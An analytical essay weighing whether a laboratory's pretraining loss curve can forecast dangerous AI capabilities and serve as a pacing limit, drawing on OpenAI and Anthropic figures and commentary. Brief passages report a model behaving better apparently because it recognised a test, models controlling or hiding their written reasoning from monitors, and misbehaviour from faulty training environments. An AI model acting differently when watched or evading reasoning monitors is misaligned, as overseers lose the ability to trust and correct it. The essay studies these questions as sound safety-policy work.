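An ability may also appear without any earlier sign in the loss on relevant text. Below Gu and colleagues' threshold, a model learns almost nothing about the domain, so its loss there stays nearly flat and a fitted curve would predict no progress. Their formula could still help forecast the ability if the developer can vary how often each fact appears. The developer could find the lowest frequency at which models of several sizes learn a fact, then extrapolate to estimate how large a model must be to learn the facts of interest.

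The objection is weakest for propensity. A model can become better at predicting stories about both well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, so a lower loss on text about AI doesn't show which behavior it will choose. Many of the documents that made Tice and colleagues' model safer describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model learned to predict descriptions of misbehavior while becoming less likely to misbehave. A developer could compare the probabilities the model gives to a harmful and a harmless action in a scenario, but that tests behavior and needs new scenarios for each kind of misbehavior.

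## Whether a laboratory's loss curve can forecast dangerous capabilities

A developer publishing a single loss curve has to choose which text to measure it on, and OpenAI chose its own code. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a sample of that code and proposed that AI developers use the measure to decide when to slow down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws on web text, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

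Both companies say they want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, so they disagree mostly about what to measure.

### The case for one curve

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress text, and that other training methods mainly harness that intelligence. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an efficient code can store a token in −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or 1.43 bits per token, for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 0.761, or 1.10 bits, for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

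机器之心 also lists the practical advantages that Pachocki sees in using loss. Loss summarizes many abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores do. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has a test for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Avoiding a ceiling matters more as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reported that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

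OpenAI says that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.69, a model assigns the correct token a probability of one half on average (using the geometric mean), but that point has no special significance in the scaling laws.

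Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that current tests may not cover them. Anyone with the data can check whether loss reaches the window, but a forecast that names no ability is hard to prove wrong. As Eliezer Yudkowsky commented in a post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale.

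Experiments on loss thresholds give only limited support for forecasting dangerous capabilities from a laboratory's loss curve. Du and colleagues found that abilities appeared at about the same loss in models trained on one fixed data mixture, but OpenAI's curve spans about four years of models, which may have been trained on different mixtures.

### How fast loss is falling

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a break in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the increase could be from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

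The forecast depends heavily on the choice of rate. The table projects the unreleased model's loss from its November 2026 value of 0.732 at three rates.

| Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, METR's rate since early 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.057, average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022, METR's rate from 2022 to early 2026 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

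Which rate to use depends on why loss began to fall faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that two years of delayed research took effect at once, after OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time to fix the remaining problems, apply the backlog of research and use spare computing power in a few steps.

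The timing fits METR's break well, and gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. If it is right, some of the recent progress was a one-time catch-up, and the average of 0.057 a year is a safer guide than 0.156. But gw infers much of this from public remarks and outside estimates of how long training runs take. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

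Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. The blog argues that an artifact is unlikely to explain the curve. All the models were tested on the same sample, which should make differences between them more reliable than the individual values.

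GPT-4o's new tokenizer could matter more. Its larger vocabulary tends to raise the loss per token, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve understates progress in that period and makes the later acceleration look larger. But a single change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

Anthropic's curve provides a partial check. According to 机器之心, its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. Without the unreleased models the speed-up is smaller but still clear, since loss fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 in September, or about 0.031 a year from April.

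Techkoll reports that METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, since a company with no backlog has less to catch up on.

### A yardstick made of code

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) says Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, while *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) mentions only the company's own data and units.

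Two commentators came close to asking whether the training mixture could explain some of the improvement. O’Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity depends on the dataset's distribution as well as the tokenizer. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to put in the mixture, though he doesn't connect this with OpenAI's choice of test text. Together, these remarks raise the possibility that a developer could lower the published loss by training on more code, without an equal gain elsewhere.

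Smaller experiments show that loss can fall sharply on one kind of text without improving on another. When Roberts and colleagues added rewritten pages to a training set, loss on code fell by 37%, while loss on C4 web pages didn't improve.

The scaling law for code gives a rough estimate of how much more code OpenAI would have needed. Suppose that log-perplexity started at 0.90, about where it was for GPT-4o, and that all the reducible loss came from a lack of code. The table uses Luo and colleagues' data exponent of 0.298 to show how many times more code would lower log-perplexity to 0.761.

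| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at the start | Reducible loss at 0.761 | Increase in code needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.761 | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.461 | 2.4 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.161 | 8 times |

These are minimum figures, because more code can't remove the loss caused by a model's limited size. Even so, if the irreducible loss is low, roughly doubling the amount of code could account for most of the drop. If it is 0.6, a developer whose data was already 20% code couldn't achieve the drop just by changing that share. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown irreducible loss as a weakness of the measure.

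The results in mathematics are some evidence that OpenAI's models improved at more than code. But reinforcement learning also contributed to those models' abilities, so the results don't establish how much the base models improved outside code.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations with little extra work by measuring its saved base models' loss on fixed samples of web pages, mathematics, biology papers and other companies' code. If all the loss curves bent in early 2026, the likely cause would be better training methods or more compute. If only the curves for OpenAI's code and other companies' code bent, a change in the data mixture would be more likely. If loss fell much faster on OpenAI's code than on other companies' code, the models might just have learned the conventions of OpenAI's code.

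Code is a more reasonable choice for forecasting some dangers than others. Understanding code is central to finding software flaws and to automating AI research, which is the danger that worries both companies here. The choice is less reasonable for knowledge useful for biological weapons, because data-filtering experiments have changed that knowledge with little effect on general measures.

### Loss and capability scores

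Kaplan first objects that loss measures only the base model and misses what reinforcement learning adds. He compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies' losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
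| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
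| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, but this doesn't affect comparisons within one company.

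These examples are good evidence against using loss alone to compare models that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence against using it to compare models with similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the large-scale reasoning training used for o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score. Among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onward, the model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. Anthropic's post-training probably improved over those months too, so lower loss may not explain all of the increase in scores.

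According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability just because a model's loss is high. A loss curve can still suggest that a model is strong enough to worry about.

Loss and capability scores also sped up at different times. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while its loss hardly changed. The score then rose by 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. A forecaster who estimated the relation between loss and score from either period would have been badly wrong about the other.

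Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers suggested on 5 December. A model's score depends both on its base model and on how well it uses a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect the second factor. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come mostly from better use of output tokens, and its recent gains more from better base models. That could keep the index rising steadily even though loss suddenly began to fall faster.

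The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. It fits another OpenAI finding, mentioned by 机器之心, that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. A direct test would score all 13 models with the same small limit on output tokens. If scores under that limit bent upward in 2026, the explanation would be much more convincing.

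*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of the blogger's comments that continued into late 2026, points out that the two companies' scores also accelerated at different times. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, possibly because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took effect later at Anthropic. If so, some of the close match between loss and score in the recent Claude models may be a coincidence of timing.

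### Turning loss into a limit

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they reach a safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

The usual alternative to a limit on loss is a limit on training compute, but Anthropic has given a good reason to prefer loss. According to 机器之心, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and says that training compute now reflects ability much less well than loss does. A limit on loss would account for those improvements, which a limit on the compute of a single run would miss.

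Comparing companies' losses would require a common unit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits the same code into 30% more tokens than another's, and both companies' models predict the whole text equally well. If the model with fewer tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.761, the other would have 0.585, far below Pachocki's window. OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this isn't hard. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

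Kaplan's second objection, that a company could deliberately manipulate its loss, is a harder problem. 机器之心 lists several ways to make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the final product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so making it look worse costs a company almost nothing. Making a general capability score look worse would require selling a weaker product or lying about the results.

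In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. A smaller distortion would be harder to notice. If a model assigned probabilities 100 times too low to 1% of the tokens in the test text, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046. At METR's recent rate, that would hide more than three months of progress. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops. Davidmanheim thinks that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

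Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could make development more dangerous. Companies might respond by giving smaller base models much more reinforcement learning, which can amplify mistakes in the rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and 机器之心 reports that the company has linked some recent misbehavior to faulty ones.

As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. In an automated test for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the models scored as follows:

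- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but this only weakly supports the objection. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved well because it identified the situation as a likely test. The comparison also doesn't address the choice that a loss limit would create, because it doesn't compare a small model with heavy reinforcement learning to a large one with less.

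Stronger base models also pose a risk, because they may reason without writing their thoughts down, which would make them harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

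Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They already favor slowing down, so they worry less about whether loss can forecast a particular danger. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole its research, progress could jump. If gw is right about OpenAI, the first months of 2026 show how fast loss can fall when a backlog of research comes into use.

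They also think current base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could help build more capable models despite the limit, so a lasting slowdown would need rules that cover more than pretraining. They would also limit progress in pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also track general capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 机器之心, he also wants embedded outside evaluators to test unreleased models, and supports a delay of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research.

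### Forecasts from benchmark scores

A forecaster can extend the trend in benchmark scores instead of loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, an index of unusual programming tasks.

An index like this has to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. For mathematics, Epoch AI used the formula

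probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, raising θ two units above b raises the chance to 88%.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to scores up to a given date, checked the predictions against later scores, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. On three of the four measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test couldn't establish an exact growth rate.

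The winning method benefits from hindsight. The tests on the Epoch index began with data up to June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A forecaster at that time could not have fitted a trend line for reasoning models, or known from the older scores that a faster trend was coming.

Since then, extending the existing trend in scores would have given a more accurate forecast than expecting scores to accelerate along with loss. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but METR found no new break at that point in either the Epoch index or its own index.

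Benchmark forecasts also depend on the domain. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. It cautions that abilities may not have improved as quickly where answers are harder to check.

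The method also needs at least a few successes. If no model can do a task yet, all the scores are zero, and the formula can show only that the task is too hard for current models. Loss on text relevant to the task might reveal progress before any model succeeds.
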